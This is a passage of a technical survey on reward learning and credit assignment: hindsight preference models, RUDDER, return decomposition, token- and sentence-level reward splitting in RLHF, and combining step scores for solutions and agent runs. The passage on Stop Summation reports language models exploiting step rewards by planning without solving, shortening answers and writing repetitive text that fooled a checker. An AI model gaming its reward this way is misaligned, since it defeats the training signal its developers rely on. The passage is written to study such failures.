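Gao and colleagues propose hindsight preference learning, which lets a step's reward depend on the steps that come after it. They illustrate the idea with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that ends well 10% of the time and badly 90% of the time. The data contain four comparisons. In two, a clip of a winning gamble beats a safe clip. In another, a winning gamble beats a losing one, and in the last, a safe clip beats a losing gamble.

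Winning gambles are overrepresented in these data, so a Markov model may give some of the credit for winning to the decision to gamble. The researchers trained a Markov model and a hindsight model 500 times each. Both models predicted all four answers correctly in every run. The hindsight model also consistently rated the safe action above gambling, but the Markov model rated gambling higher in almost half of its runs.

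The hindsight model can give the gamble one reward when a win follows and another when a loss follows, say +1 and −1. Before training the agent, the program averages these rewards according to how often each outcome occurs in a large set of unlabelled recordings:

reward for gambling = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

The average is below the safe action's 0. In realistic tasks, a long sequence of states and actions follows. A second network compresses such sequences into short lists of numbers and generates typical sequences to average over.

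On the human comparisons of hopping and walking robots, the hindsight method averaged 90.0 points, compared with 80.6 for Preference Transformer and 77.7 for the Markov model. The difference was larger for a robot hand that has to turn a pen. With recordings of human demonstrations, the hindsight method scored 70.9, Preference Transformer 11.2 and the Markov model 14.1. Imitating the preferred clips without using any reward scored 36.4, more than either of the other two reward models.

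After the averaging, the reward depends only on the current state and action. This suits an agent without memory, but it can erase a preference about history. The hindsight model can learn that amber on the left shutter is good when amber follows and bad when blue follows. But if the robot in the recordings used each colour half the time, averaging gives amber and blue the same reward, and a robot trained on that reward has no reason to match the shutters. The average also depends on what the recorded robot tended to do next, so it may be wrong for a robot that behaves differently.

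In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) also use a transformer, which they train to score a four-legged robot's speed control, stability and smoothness separately. At each step, the robot's reward is the change in a weighted total of these scores. In simulations on four types of terrain, the resulting policies did as well as or better than policies trained with an expert's hand-written reward. A language model made all the comparisons used to train the transformer, so the results are not evidence about human preferences.

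### What does a better fit show?

A model with memory may fit human judgments better because people care about the history itself. But there are at least three other possible reasons:

- **The state is incomplete.** The viewer may notice something that the state leaves out, such as whether the agent is carrying a key.
- **The viewer is thinking ahead.** A robot's earlier steps may suggest what it will do after the clip ends.
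- **The network learns more easily.** A transformer may find a more useful reward from the same data even if the preferences are Markov.

Preference Transformer's results support the last explanation. When a program made the comparisons in the maze by adding up the task's rewards, the transformer still scored 50.0, compared with 26.3 for the Markov model. This lead of about 24 points is most of the 29-point lead it had with human comparisons. Kim and colleagues suggest that the history helps the network produce a better-shaped reward. In the hopping and walking tasks, the transformer led by only half a point with the program's comparisons and by 21 points with human ones. This difference is weaker evidence of history dependence than it first appears, because the 21-point lead shrank to 3 points when Gao and colleagues tested the two models again.

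Another problem is that the scores measure how well a policy performs on the benchmark's reward, which may differ from what people want. In the data that Kim and colleagues collected, the researchers' labels often differed from the program's. For example, the program ranked a robot higher for being closer to the goal even though it had flipped over. A model that captured people's preferences more accurately could therefore get a lower score.

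The benchmark is also a weak test of learned rewards. Choi and colleagues cite evidence that on the collection of recordings used in the maze and running experiments, standard algorithms can learn good policies even from completely wrong rewards. These algorithms avoid actions that are rare in the recordings, and that alone can be enough to keep a robot moving. Testing how well each model predicts human choices it wasn't trained on would be more direct.

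An incomplete state is also hard to distinguish from a history-dependent preference. Early and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden information is in the environment or in the viewer's mind, and call the choice between these descriptions a matter of taste. That is reasonable for fitting a model, but the difference matters to a designer, because a sensor can add whether the robot has a key to the state, while the robot has to infer the viewer's mood.

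The hidden state may also represent a bias. Early and colleagues imagine a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings. If ratings follow the peak-end rule, the planner could raise them by concentrating the budget on a few key moments, even if the rest of the holiday got worse. They leave open whether a system should cater to such a bias, but argue that the model has to include it either way. Otherwise, the bias will distort the planner's estimates of which activities people enjoy.

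### An experiment to separate the explanations

A simulator that can save and restore its complete state would allow a cleaner test. Suppose a robot performs two tricks, each of which can be a spin or a jump, and returns to exactly the same state after each one. Viewers watch the whole performance, so they have nothing left to predict. They answer two questions:

- After a spin, is it better to jump or to spin again?
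- After a jump, is it better to jump again or to spin?

This is a version of the log-odds test for additive preferences. If the rewards depend only on the simulator's state and the robot's action, viewers should choose the jump equally often in both cases.

Suppose that, across a few hundred answers, 70% choose the jump after a spin but only 30% choose it after a jump. This reversal is stronger evidence that preferences depend on history than a fall from 70% to 60% would be. A dramatic first trick might distract viewers and move the split towards 50%, but distraction alone wouldn't make most of them prefer the other option.

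For an existing data set where a model with memory already does better, researchers could test the other explanations one at a time:

| Possible explanation | Change to make | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The state is incomplete | Give the Markov model the simulator's full state | It predicts new choices as well as the model with memory |
| Viewers are thinking ahead | Show how every episode ends | The model with memory loses its advantage |
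| The network learns more easily | Train the same transformer without access to earlier steps | It predicts new choices just as well |

Several explanations could each account for part of the advantage, so the researchers would need to measure how much of it each change removes. The transformer without access to earlier steps is an especially useful control because it has the same size and structure as the full model. The experiments above compared a transformer with a small Markov network, which changed both the architecture and the available information.

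If the reversal remains, the researchers could show viewers their two answers side by side and ask whether they still agree with both. A viewer who likes variety can explain why the jump is better after a spin, while one who answered on a passing impression may want to change an answer.

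## Can one score for a whole trajectory be divided among its steps?

Often the only feedback on a trajectory is one score at the end, such as a customer's rating or the profit on a repaired watch. The recurrent models in the previous section inferred step rewards from such scores to recover what the scores depended on. Researchers also divide scores among steps because an agent learns slowly when all its reward arrives at the end. They call this return decomposition.

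Q-learning and similar algorithms update the estimate for each step from the estimate for the next one. In the simplest version, information about the score moves back only one step per episode. If every update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, then after 20 episodes of 20 steps, the estimate for the first step has moved 10⁻²⁰ of the way.

Monte Carlo methods credit each action with the whole return that followed it. The first step is therefore credited after a single episode, but its credit includes the effects of everything that happened later. Suppose the choice between two options at the first step changes the return by 1 point, and each of 50 later steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An agent needs about 400 episodes of each option to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.5. If the difference appeared in an immediate reward with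 only one step's noise, the agent would need 8 episodes of each.

### Rewarding changes in the prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, turn the late score into immediate rewards by predicting it:

1. The agent completes some episodes, and the program records the final return of each.
2. An LSTM learns to predict the final return from every prefix of an episode.
3. The reward for each step is the new prediction minus the previous one, starting from zero.
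4. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, the program adds the difference as an extra reward at the end.

Suppose a watchmaker repairs a watch and sends it to a buyer. After the repair, the network predicts a profit of 30. Packing the watch doesn't change the prediction, but a storm delays the delivery and lowers the prediction to 22. The actual profit is 20. The rewards are 30 for the repair, 0 for packing, −8 for the storm and −2 as the final correction, for a total of 20. The watchmaker can judge the decision to repair by the 30, without the noise from the weather.

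With perfect predictions, each step's reward includes everything the step is expected to lead to, so the agent can compare actions by their average immediate reward. This reward is the difference between two predictions, so it generally depends on the previous step as well as the current one. RUDDER therefore doesn't assume that the true score is a sum of Markov rewards.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the optimal policies stay the same if every policy has the same expected return under the new rewards as under the old ones. Keeping each episode's total reward unchanged guarantees this, so poor predictions slow down learning but don't change the optimal policies.

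The guarantee applies to undiscounted returns. Suppose one action leads to 10 points nine steps later and another earns 6 points now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 10 points are worth only 3.9 now, so the second action is better. Moving the 10 points to the first step makes the first action better if the agent still discounts. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) proposes moving rewards in this way, to the earlier events that best explain an outcome, and allows discounting afterwards. It argues that discounting weakens the signal for early actions however relevant they were.

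Two other papers apply the same idea to language models. *RREDCoT* (2026) credits each segment of a model's reasoning with the change it makes in the expected final reward. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a segment raises the chance of reaching it from 0.3 to 0.7, the segment receives 0.4. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) divides the outcome of a conversation among its turns. The last turn receives the outcome minus all the credit already given, so the credits always add up to the outcome.

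### How many episodes does this save?

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a task in which only the first action matters. One of the two options earns a bonus, but random events hide it, and the agent sees only the total at the end. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to learn the right choice over 100 trials:

| Steps of delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
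| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed as the delay grew. In another task, an agent had to accept a loss of 50 points on its second move to gain 150 points at the end. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes, the best form of reward shaping about 36,000, and Q-learning about 187,000. But the researchers left Monte Carlo methods out of this comparison, noting that they solve the task very quickly.

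The gains were smaller on 52 Atari games, where the researchers added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. RUDDER learned faster than plain PPO in 32 games and slower in 20, and its final score was higher in 29 and lower in 23. Many of these games give frequent rewards, which leaves RUDDER little to improve. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that prediction errors can create spurious rewards.

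The prediction network takes time to train, too. In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, Selvakumar (2026) reran RUDDER on a watch-repair task with 50 steps between the decision and the payoff. RUDDER needed 3,327 episodes on average, with a range of 1,603 to 10,936 across 20 runs. Selvakumar's own method needed 1,532 on average. It uses statistical tests to find which parts of the state the agent's actions control, and gives credit only to the decisions that change those parts. The method is practical only when the state is small and fully visible.

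### Looking for one fixed reward per step

RUDDER may give the same action different rewards in different episodes. Other methods look for a Markov reward, which any standard algorithm can use.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) estimates these rewards by least squares. The method counts how often each state–action pair occurs in each trajectory and finds the rewards whose totals best match the scores. For example, if a trajectory with two steps of type x and one of type y scores 7, and a trajectory with one x and three y scores 11, the rewards must be 2 for x and 3 for y. The method assumes that each score is the sum of the steps' rewards, plus noise.

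Real tasks rarely provide enough scores to determine the rewards uniquely. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* that there are far fewer trajectory scores than steps, so many sets of rewards fit the scores, and some of them are of little use for training. Adding up a reward for every step of a long trajectory also takes a lot of computation.

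Their method addresses both problems by predicting the total from a random sample of steps. If a trajectory has 1,000 steps and the program samples 50, it adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies by 20. This estimate is accurate only if the rewards within a trajectory are similar. Ren and colleagues prove that training on it is equivalent to ordinary least squares plus a penalty for rewards that vary within a trajectory. The penalty shrinks as the sample grows and disappears when the sample includes every step. The method still assumes that a sum of Markov rewards approximates the true score.

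At the other extreme, when the sample is a single step, the method becomes uniform redistribution. Every step of a trajectory receives an equal share of the score, and the reward for a state–action pair is the average share it received across all trajectories. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020), which introduced a version of this rule, calls it "non-committal" credit assignment. The rule doesn't assume that the true score is a sum, but it still produces a Markov reward, which has the usual limits on what it can represent.

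*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cuts each trajectory in two at a random point. A recurrent network learns to score the two parts so that their scores add up to the score of the whole. The reward for a step is how much adding it raises the score of the part before it. A second network averages this amount over the histories that can precede the step, which makes the reward Markov.

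Lin and colleagues assume that the true score is a sum over steps, and they use this assumption to argue that the new rewards lead to a nearly optimal policy. They say that the method can relax the assumption, because the score of a part may be any function of its steps. But the method can go beyond sums only to the extent that the scores of the two parts fail to add up to the score of the whole. Suppose any beginning can be followed by any ending, and the two scores add up exactly wherever the trajectory is cut. Then no step before a cut can affect the value of a step after it. Since there is a cut between every pair of consecutive steps, no step can affect the value of any other, and the true score must be a sum.

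### Sum-form and past-invariant scores

*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) defines two properties of delayed rewards that help show where fixed rewards stop working. A delayed reward is *sum-form* if it is the sum of a fixed reward for each state and action. It is *past-invariant* if the ranking of any two endings of equal length does not depend on what came before.

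Every sum-form score is past-invariant, but some past-invariant scores are not sum-form, because the past can still change how much better one ending is than another. Past-invariance is weaker than the memorylessness axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, which also covers gambles between endings.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that some past-invariant scores still require an agent to remember the past. Suppose three endings are worth 0, 1 and 10 after one beginning, and 0, 9 and 10 after another. Their order is the same in both cases. But if the agent can choose between the middle ending and a coin flip between the other two, it should flip the coin after the first beginning and take the middle ending after the second.

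Han and colleagues estimate the value of everything since the last reward instead of dividing the score. In the version they recommend, this estimate is the sum of one number for the history and another for the current step. Only the second number affects the agent's choice of action, which makes training more stable and also means that the history can't change which action looks best.

### A key and a door

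Suppose a robot scores 1 if it picks up a key and then opens a door, and 0 otherwise. Trying the door is better than doing nothing if the robot has already picked up the key, but the two are equally good if it hasn't. The score is therefore not past-invariant, and so not sum-form either.

In one successful trajectory, the robot picks up the key, waits for a step and opens the door. The 1 point can be divided in several ways:

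| Rule | Key | Waiting | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the score so far | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in the prediction, if the robot tries the door half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change in the prediction, if it tries the door 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Equal split | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first three rows all assign credit using differences between prefix scores. If a prefix's score reflects only what the robot has achieved so far, opening the door gets all the credit. If it is the predicted final score, as in RUDDER, picking up the key gets credit for making success likely. That credit depends on how the robot usually behaves. Once the robot almost always goes on to open the door, success is nearly certain when it picks up the key, so opening the door gets only 0.1.

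Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values to game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint profit. A step's Shapley value is how much it raises the score when the steps are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Whichever of the key and the door is added second raises the score from 0 to 1. Each comes second in half the orders, so each gets half. Waiting never changes the score, so it gets nothing.

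This division doesn't depend on the robot's habits, but it requires a score for every combination of steps, including combinations that never occurred. Thirty steps have more than a billion combinations, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample. A step's share also depends on the other steps in the trajectory. If the robot picks up a spare key instead of waiting, the first key's share falls from 1/2 to 1/6, even though it is just as useful for opening the door. The spare key also gets 1/6, and the door's share rises to 2/3.

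A fixed reward can't reflect such changes. Suppose the state doesn't record whether the robot has the key, and the robot picks up the key half the time and, independently, tries the door half the time. If skipping an action earns nothing, least squares assigns a reward of 1/3 to each action. The predicted total is then 2/3 for doing both and 1/3 for doing only one, so trying the locked door without the key earns 1/3 even though it achieves nothing.

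This error can change what the robot does. Suppose fetching the key lowers the score by half a point. Fetching the key and opening the door is then worth 0.5, while going straight to the door is worth 0. Least squares now assigns −1/6 to the key and still 1/3 to the door. Under these rewards, the best plan is to skip the key and try the locked door. The theorem about optimal policies doesn't apply here, because the new rewards don't preserve the totals. More trajectories of the same kind wouldn't fix the error, but recording in the state whether the robot has the key would.

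### Dividing a response among its tokens

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When developers train a model with reinforcement learning, a reward model usually scores the complete response. The last token receives the whole score, and the others receive nothing except a penalty if the model strays too far from its original behaviour.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score by attention. A reward model based on a transformer computes how strongly its final judgment draws on each token. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), takes these weights from the last layer and gives each token a matching share of the score. The shares add up to the original score, so the best policy doesn't change. The table shows the average reward during training, compared with leaving the score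 at the end and with splitting it equally:

| Task | Score at the end | Equal split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In the film-review task, ABC matched the standard method's best level in less than half as many training steps. In dialogue, another language model preferred ABC's answers to the standard method's 69% of the time. But an equal split, which contains no information about which tokens matter, produced 86% of ABC's gain in average reward on that task.

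Attention weights are never negative, so all the tokens in a response receive credit with the same sign. If a response scores 0.8 and a false claim in it receives 30% of the attention, the claim is credited with 0.24, even if the response would have scored higher without it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, avoid this by applying the prefix-difference identity to the reward model itself. The reward model scores the response after every token, and each token's reward is the change in that score. The rewards add up to the score of the full response minus a constant that depends only on the user's question, so the best policy again stays the same. The method needs no additional training or human labels.

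On a question-answering task, RED raised the reward model's average score for all three language models that Li and colleagues tested. They also had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of each model before reinforcement learning. The first number in each cell is the percentage of wins and the second is the percentage of losses:

| Base model | PPO | PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 33.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 |
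| LLaMA3-8B | 38.0 / 25.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 / 22.0 | 33.5 / 28.5 |

The improvement is large for the first model. For the other two, RED increased wins and losses by about the same amount, so GPT-4's verdicts show no clear benefit. ABC did worse than plain PPO with both LLaMA models on this task. Li and colleagues attribute this to attention weights being a poor indicator of what affects the score.

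RED scores partial responses with a standard reward model, which was trained only to score complete ones. Its score for half a sentence may reflect that the sentence is unfinished rather than how good the response is likely to become. RUDDER doesn't share this weakness because its network learns to predict the final score from a prefix.

### Sentences before tokens

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that tokens are too small a unit to start with when dividing a response's score. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and these are properties of sentences. A score for a whole response is also noisy, and dividing it very finely can amplify the noise.

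Their method divides the score in two stages. In the first, it replaces each sentence with several variants and records how much the reward model's score changes. It uses these changes to estimate which shifts in a sentence's meaning would affect the score most. It calculates each sentence's share with a formula based on Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a joint gain fairly between negotiating parties. The formula is meant to prevent one striking sentence from receiving nearly all the credit. In the second stage, a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens, again with positive weights that add up to 1. The network learns these weights while the language model trains.

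Chen and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on a data set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini then compared its answers with those of models trained in other ways:

| Compared with | S2T-RLHF wins | S2T-RLHF loses |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the end | 53% | 37% |
| ABC | 52% | 38% |
| SCAR, which uses Shapley values | 48% | 43% |
| Sentence shares only | 55% | 35% |
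| Token shares only | 49% | 42% |

The lead over SCAR shrank to 46% against 44% when a separate reward model was the judge. Sentence shares made the early stages of training more stable, especially at high learning rates, but the last two rows show that the full method beat the sentence-only version by more than it beat the token-only version. Token shares therefore seem to improve the final answers, which complicates the argument for sentences. As with ABC, all the shares are positive, so a bad sentence in a well-scored response still gets some of the credit.

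### Does a useful division show what a person valued?

Dividing a score among steps can speed up training even if the division doesn't reflect how a person valued each part. Li and colleagues tested this indirectly by adding random noise to every token's reward and adjusting the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between tokens, the model did better than with a single score at the end. Better training therefore isn't evidence that the credit given to each part is accurate.

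Chen and colleagues chose the bargaining formula because it gives smooth and balanced shares, and they say other rules with similar properties could replace it. They don't present the shares as a description of anyone's judgment.

Many reward functions can fit the same set of comparisons between clips. To choose among them, *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) trains a transformer to predict what happens next in a clip and measures how much attention the transformer gives each step. The reward model then learns to fit the comparisons while also dividing each clip's predicted total reward in proportion to this attention. The paper's reasoning is that people who judge behaviour attend mainly to the moments that summarise it, and that these moments also best predict what follows.

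On simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained this way earned 20% more of the true reward on average than those from earlier methods, and some needed only half as many comparisons to reach an 80% success rate. But the true reward in these tests was a hand-written sum over steps, so the results don't show that the transformer attends to the same moments as a person.

Asking people directly wouldn't necessarily produce shares either. If we ask the robot's owner how much worse the successful run would have been without the key, the correct answer is 1 point. The correct answer for the door is also 1 point, because each step was necessary. The answers add up to 2 points for a run that was worth 1. A program can halve them to restore the total, but it would then be following a convention for dividing credit rather than reporting the owner's estimate of what either step was worth.

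## What do step scores miss in long answers and agent runs?

Developers often face the reverse of return decomposition, where they have a score for each step and need one for the whole. For example, a neural network called a process reward model rates each step of a written solution. To choose the best of several solutions, or to train the language model that wrote them, a program has to combine the step scores into one number.

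### Four rules and two answers

Suppose a process reward model rates the steps of two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The first answer has three strong steps and a weak one, and the second is decent throughout:

| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 2.8 | First |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.7 | First |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.7 | Second |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.24 | Second |

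Strong steps make up for the weak one under the sum and the mean, but they never can under the minimum. The product is in between. If the weak step scored 0.35 instead of 0.2, the first answer would have the higher product, 0.26, but still the lower minimum. The product makes most sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, because the product is then the probability that the whole answer is correct.

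The rules also treat length differently. If the second answer gains a fifth step scored 0.3, its sum rises from 2.8 to 3.1 and overtakes the first answer's, but its mean falls to 0.62, its minimum to 0.3 and its product to 0.07. Thirty nearly worthless steps scored 0.1 add up to 3.0, more than the sum for either original answer. This advantage for longer answers depends on where the scores' zero point is set, which is arbitrary. If we subtract 0.5 from every score, weak steps lower the sum. The product is biased toward shorter answers. Twenty steps scored 0.95 have a product of 0.36, while five steps scored 0.85 have a product of 0.44.

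If the step scores are fixed, multiplying them ranks answers the same way as adding their logarithms, so the product is equivalent to an additive score. Taking the minimum isn't additive, because how much one step matters depends on the scores of the others.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on the task. Taking the minimum score suits a proof, which one false step invalidates, but not a travel guide, which can survive a dull paragraph. The minimum also can't distinguish an answer with one bad step from an answer in which every step is equally bad.

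### Choosing a solution and training a model

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared four rules for combining step scores into one score for a solution to a maths problem. The sum was not among them. For each problem, a program scored between 8 and 128 candidate solutions and chose the one with the highest score. On average, the chosen solution was correct 47.45% of the time with the mean, 47.34% with the minimum, 47.01% with the product and 45.88% with the maximum.

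The first three results are within half a point of each other, and even the maximum, which uses only the best step's score, did just slightly worse. One reason may be that every step after the first mistake also counts as wrong, as in the paper's worked examples, so a faulty solution has several low scores and its mean falls along with its minimum. Zhang and colleagues still used the minimum in their main experiments, reasoning that a single error invalidates a proof.

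The rule matters more in training, because a language model can change its answers to exploit it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a nine-step answer with three planning steps and six solving steps. The step rewards are 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32, which add up to 2.54 even though the final result is wrong.

Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. The three planning steps therefore get 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the first mistake gets −1.07. Training on these numbers makes planning more likely and solving less likely, so the model can learn to plan without attempting the problem.

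Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, trains on something close to the minimum. It multiplies each reward r by a weight that is larger for lower rewards:

weight(step) = exp(−r(step)/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

As the constant T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step, and each step's credit stays within the range of a single reward, however long the answer is. In the example, with T = 1, every step gets negative credit, and the first mistake gets the lowest, at −0.32. The credit for a step is still a sum of later rewards, but each reward now depends on all the other steps in the answer.

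In experiments with three language models, training on the plain sum collapsed at the start. Training on the minimum did about as well as training on whether the final answer was correct, in 30% as many training steps. The best model was trained on both, with correctness checks making up 10% of the data, and averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks.

Even with the minimum, Cheng and colleagues saw models reduce their answers to a single step or none at all. In other runs, a model produced long, highly repetitive answers that an automatic checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

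### What no rule can recover

If each step is scored in isolation, a rule that combines the scores cannot account for how the steps fit together. Suppose a guide to a day trip has four passages, each with a score of 0.9. One recommends the noon ferry to an island, and another recommends a tour of the island that starts at 10 a.m. Each is good advice on its own, but nobody can follow both. Replacing the tour with an equally good one at 2 p.m. makes the guide usable, but all four scores are still 0.9, so any rule for combining them gives both versions the same overall score.

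The guide could have other faults that its passages don't have individually:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Two passages give the same ferry times, and each is useful when read alone |
| Missing part | No passage explains how to get back |
| Order | The return journey comes before the outward one |
| Proportion | Most of the guide is about the ferry's history, with one line on its timetable |
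| Inconsistent voice | One passage addresses children and the next addresses investors |

Leaving out a step can even improve the score. If we delete the last step of the first answer above, its mean rises from 0.725 to 0.9, its minimum from 0.2 to 0.9 and its product from 0.15 to 0.73. Only the sum falls, and it would fall just as much if the deleted step had been unnecessary.

A model that scores each passage in the context of the earlier ones can give a lower score to a passage that repeats or contradicts them. Because these step scores depend on what came before, they can in principle add up to any overall score. But some faults become clear only after the passage has been scored, and a missing part has no score of its own.

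Zhang and colleagues give an example from a maths problem. A sequence starts at 1, and each term is twice the previous one plus 1. A faulty solution guesses the formula 2n − 1 and appears to prove it. The table shows the scores from a model that judges each step using only the earlier steps, from another that uses only the later steps, and from the combined method:

| Step | Using earlier steps | Using later steps | Combined |
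|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the terms 3, 7 and 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guesses the formula 2n − 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Checks the first term | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| "Proves" that the formula carries over to the next term | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Concludes that the formula is correct | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With the scores in the first column, every rule would rate this solution as nearly perfect. Judging each step without seeing the later ones only partly explains these scores. The formula gives 5 for the third term, but the first step had already calculated it as 7, so a careful reader could have rejected the guess immediately.

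Across all experiments, using both directions raised the share of correct choices from about 43.5% to 47.3%. That gain is much larger than the differences between the mean, the minimum and the product, so the context available to the model when it scores a step matters more than the rule for combining scores. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because averaging two forward-reading models did worse in all 12 comparisons.

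The backward model can also miss errors. In another solution, the writer drops a factor of 2 from an equation and then continues correctly from the wrong equation. The backward model gave the faulty step 0.63 because the later steps followed logically from it, while the forward model gave it 0.01.

### Judging the finished run

The same problem occurs with agents that operate computers, since every click in a run can be reasonable while the task remains unfinished. Three evaluation methods from 2026 handle this differently.

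Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, train agents that fix bugs in software. The paper's abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, but the reward it uses for training scores the completed run. For each bug, a language model first writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. The criteria may say which files the agent should change, what kind of change it should make, and whether it should work methodically within a reasonable number of steps. A second model then judges how well the whole run meets each criterion:

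rubric score = w₁ × (criterion 1) + w₂ × (criterion 2) + …

The rubric score is a sum over criteria rather than steps, so a criterion can refer to the relationship between distant steps, such as whether the agent repeated a test without changing anything in between. But the relationship only counts if it is in the rubric.

The rubric score s, between 0 and 1, then combines with the result of the software's tests:

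- **Tests fail:** reward = (1 − γ) × s
- **Tests pass:** reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s

Here γ is a constant between 0.5 and 1, not a discount factor. With γ = 0.7, a tidy run that fails the tests and has a rubric score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.27, while a messy run that passes with a rubric score of 0.2 receives 0.76. No failing run can receive a higher reward than a passing one, even if its process has a higher rubric score.

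On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, adding the rubric to the test results raised the success rate from 36.2% to 38.9% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 61.1% to 63.5% for one with 30 billion. Each gain is about a dozen more issues solved. The agents also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, keep the step scores but give them a supporting role. Their system turns a run into a text timeline and looks up individual screenshots when it needs more detail. It then rates the run on seven dimensions, such as progress towards completion and the reliability of the evidence for success, and puts every step into one of nine classes. Fixed rules turn these ratings into one score for the run and one for each step:

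reward = whole-run score + 2 × (average step score)

Averaging step scores prevents an agent from scoring higher just by taking more steps, but it also makes a serious mistake count for less in a longer run. One harmful step among five lowers the average ten times as much as the same step among fifty.

Wan and colleagues tested different versions of the reward by training an agent to use presentation software. The success rates on new tasks were:

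| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, whole-run score | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, whole-run score and average step score | 38.8% |

Adding the step scores to the whole-run score improved the result by about 5 points. Repeated runs typically differed from their average by about 2 points, so this one comparison is encouraging but not conclusive. The evidence that SeekJudge does better than hand-written rules is stronger, because it led by an average of 3.3 points across six combinations of agent and software, about 2.9 times the standard error.

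*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents CRATE, which uses written descriptions of a phone agent's steps, instead of step scores, to judge whether the agent completed its task. For each step, a model looks at the screen before the action and notes anything relevant to the task and what the action should do. In a final call, the model reads all these descriptions and the last screenshot, lists every condition in the task, and passes the run only if there is clear evidence that the agent met each one.

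In one run, the agent had to open two articles but opened only one. CRATE marked the run as a failure, while an earlier evaluator, SPA-Bench, marked it as a success. The fault was a missing step, so every step the agent did take could have been correct.

### How well do the parts predict the whole?

Yang and colleagues also tested how much the step descriptions contribute. They used 62 runs on a real phone, which people had checked by hand and labelled as 24 successes and 38 failures. The counts below follow from the paper's precision and recall figures for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

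| What the model read | Successes it passed | Failures it passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step descriptions and last screenshot | 22 of 24 | 8 of 38 | 52 of 62 |
| Last screenshot only | 15 of 24 | 2 of 38 | 51 of 62 |
| All screenshots and actions at once | 24 of 24 | 26 of 38 | 36 of 62 |

With the step descriptions, the model identified seven more successes than with the last screenshot alone, but it also mistook six more failures for successes, a net gain of one correct verdict. For these tasks, the final state predicted people's verdicts about as accurately as a full account of the steps, although the two led to different kinds of mistakes.

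These parts were a model's descriptions, not human ratings. A direct test would ask people to rate the parts and the whole separately and measure how well one set of ratings predicts the other. Wan and colleagues' benchmark, CUAStepBench, has the right kind of data for agents, with human verdicts on 278 runs and human labels for all 5,634 of their steps. The step labels record only whether a step was correct, so they can show how often a run fails without an incorrect step, but not how much each step mattered.

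The same comparison for long texts would need one group of readers to rate isolated passages without seeing the rest, and another group to rate the full text. If a formula based on the passage ratings predicted the overall ratings as well as another group of full-text readers did, contradictions, gaps and proportion would matter little in practice. Agreement between readers limits how well any formula can be expected to predict their ratings. On CUAStepBench, which consists of deliberately difficult cases, an independent expert agreed with the final human verdicts 81% of the time.

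### Finding the faulty step

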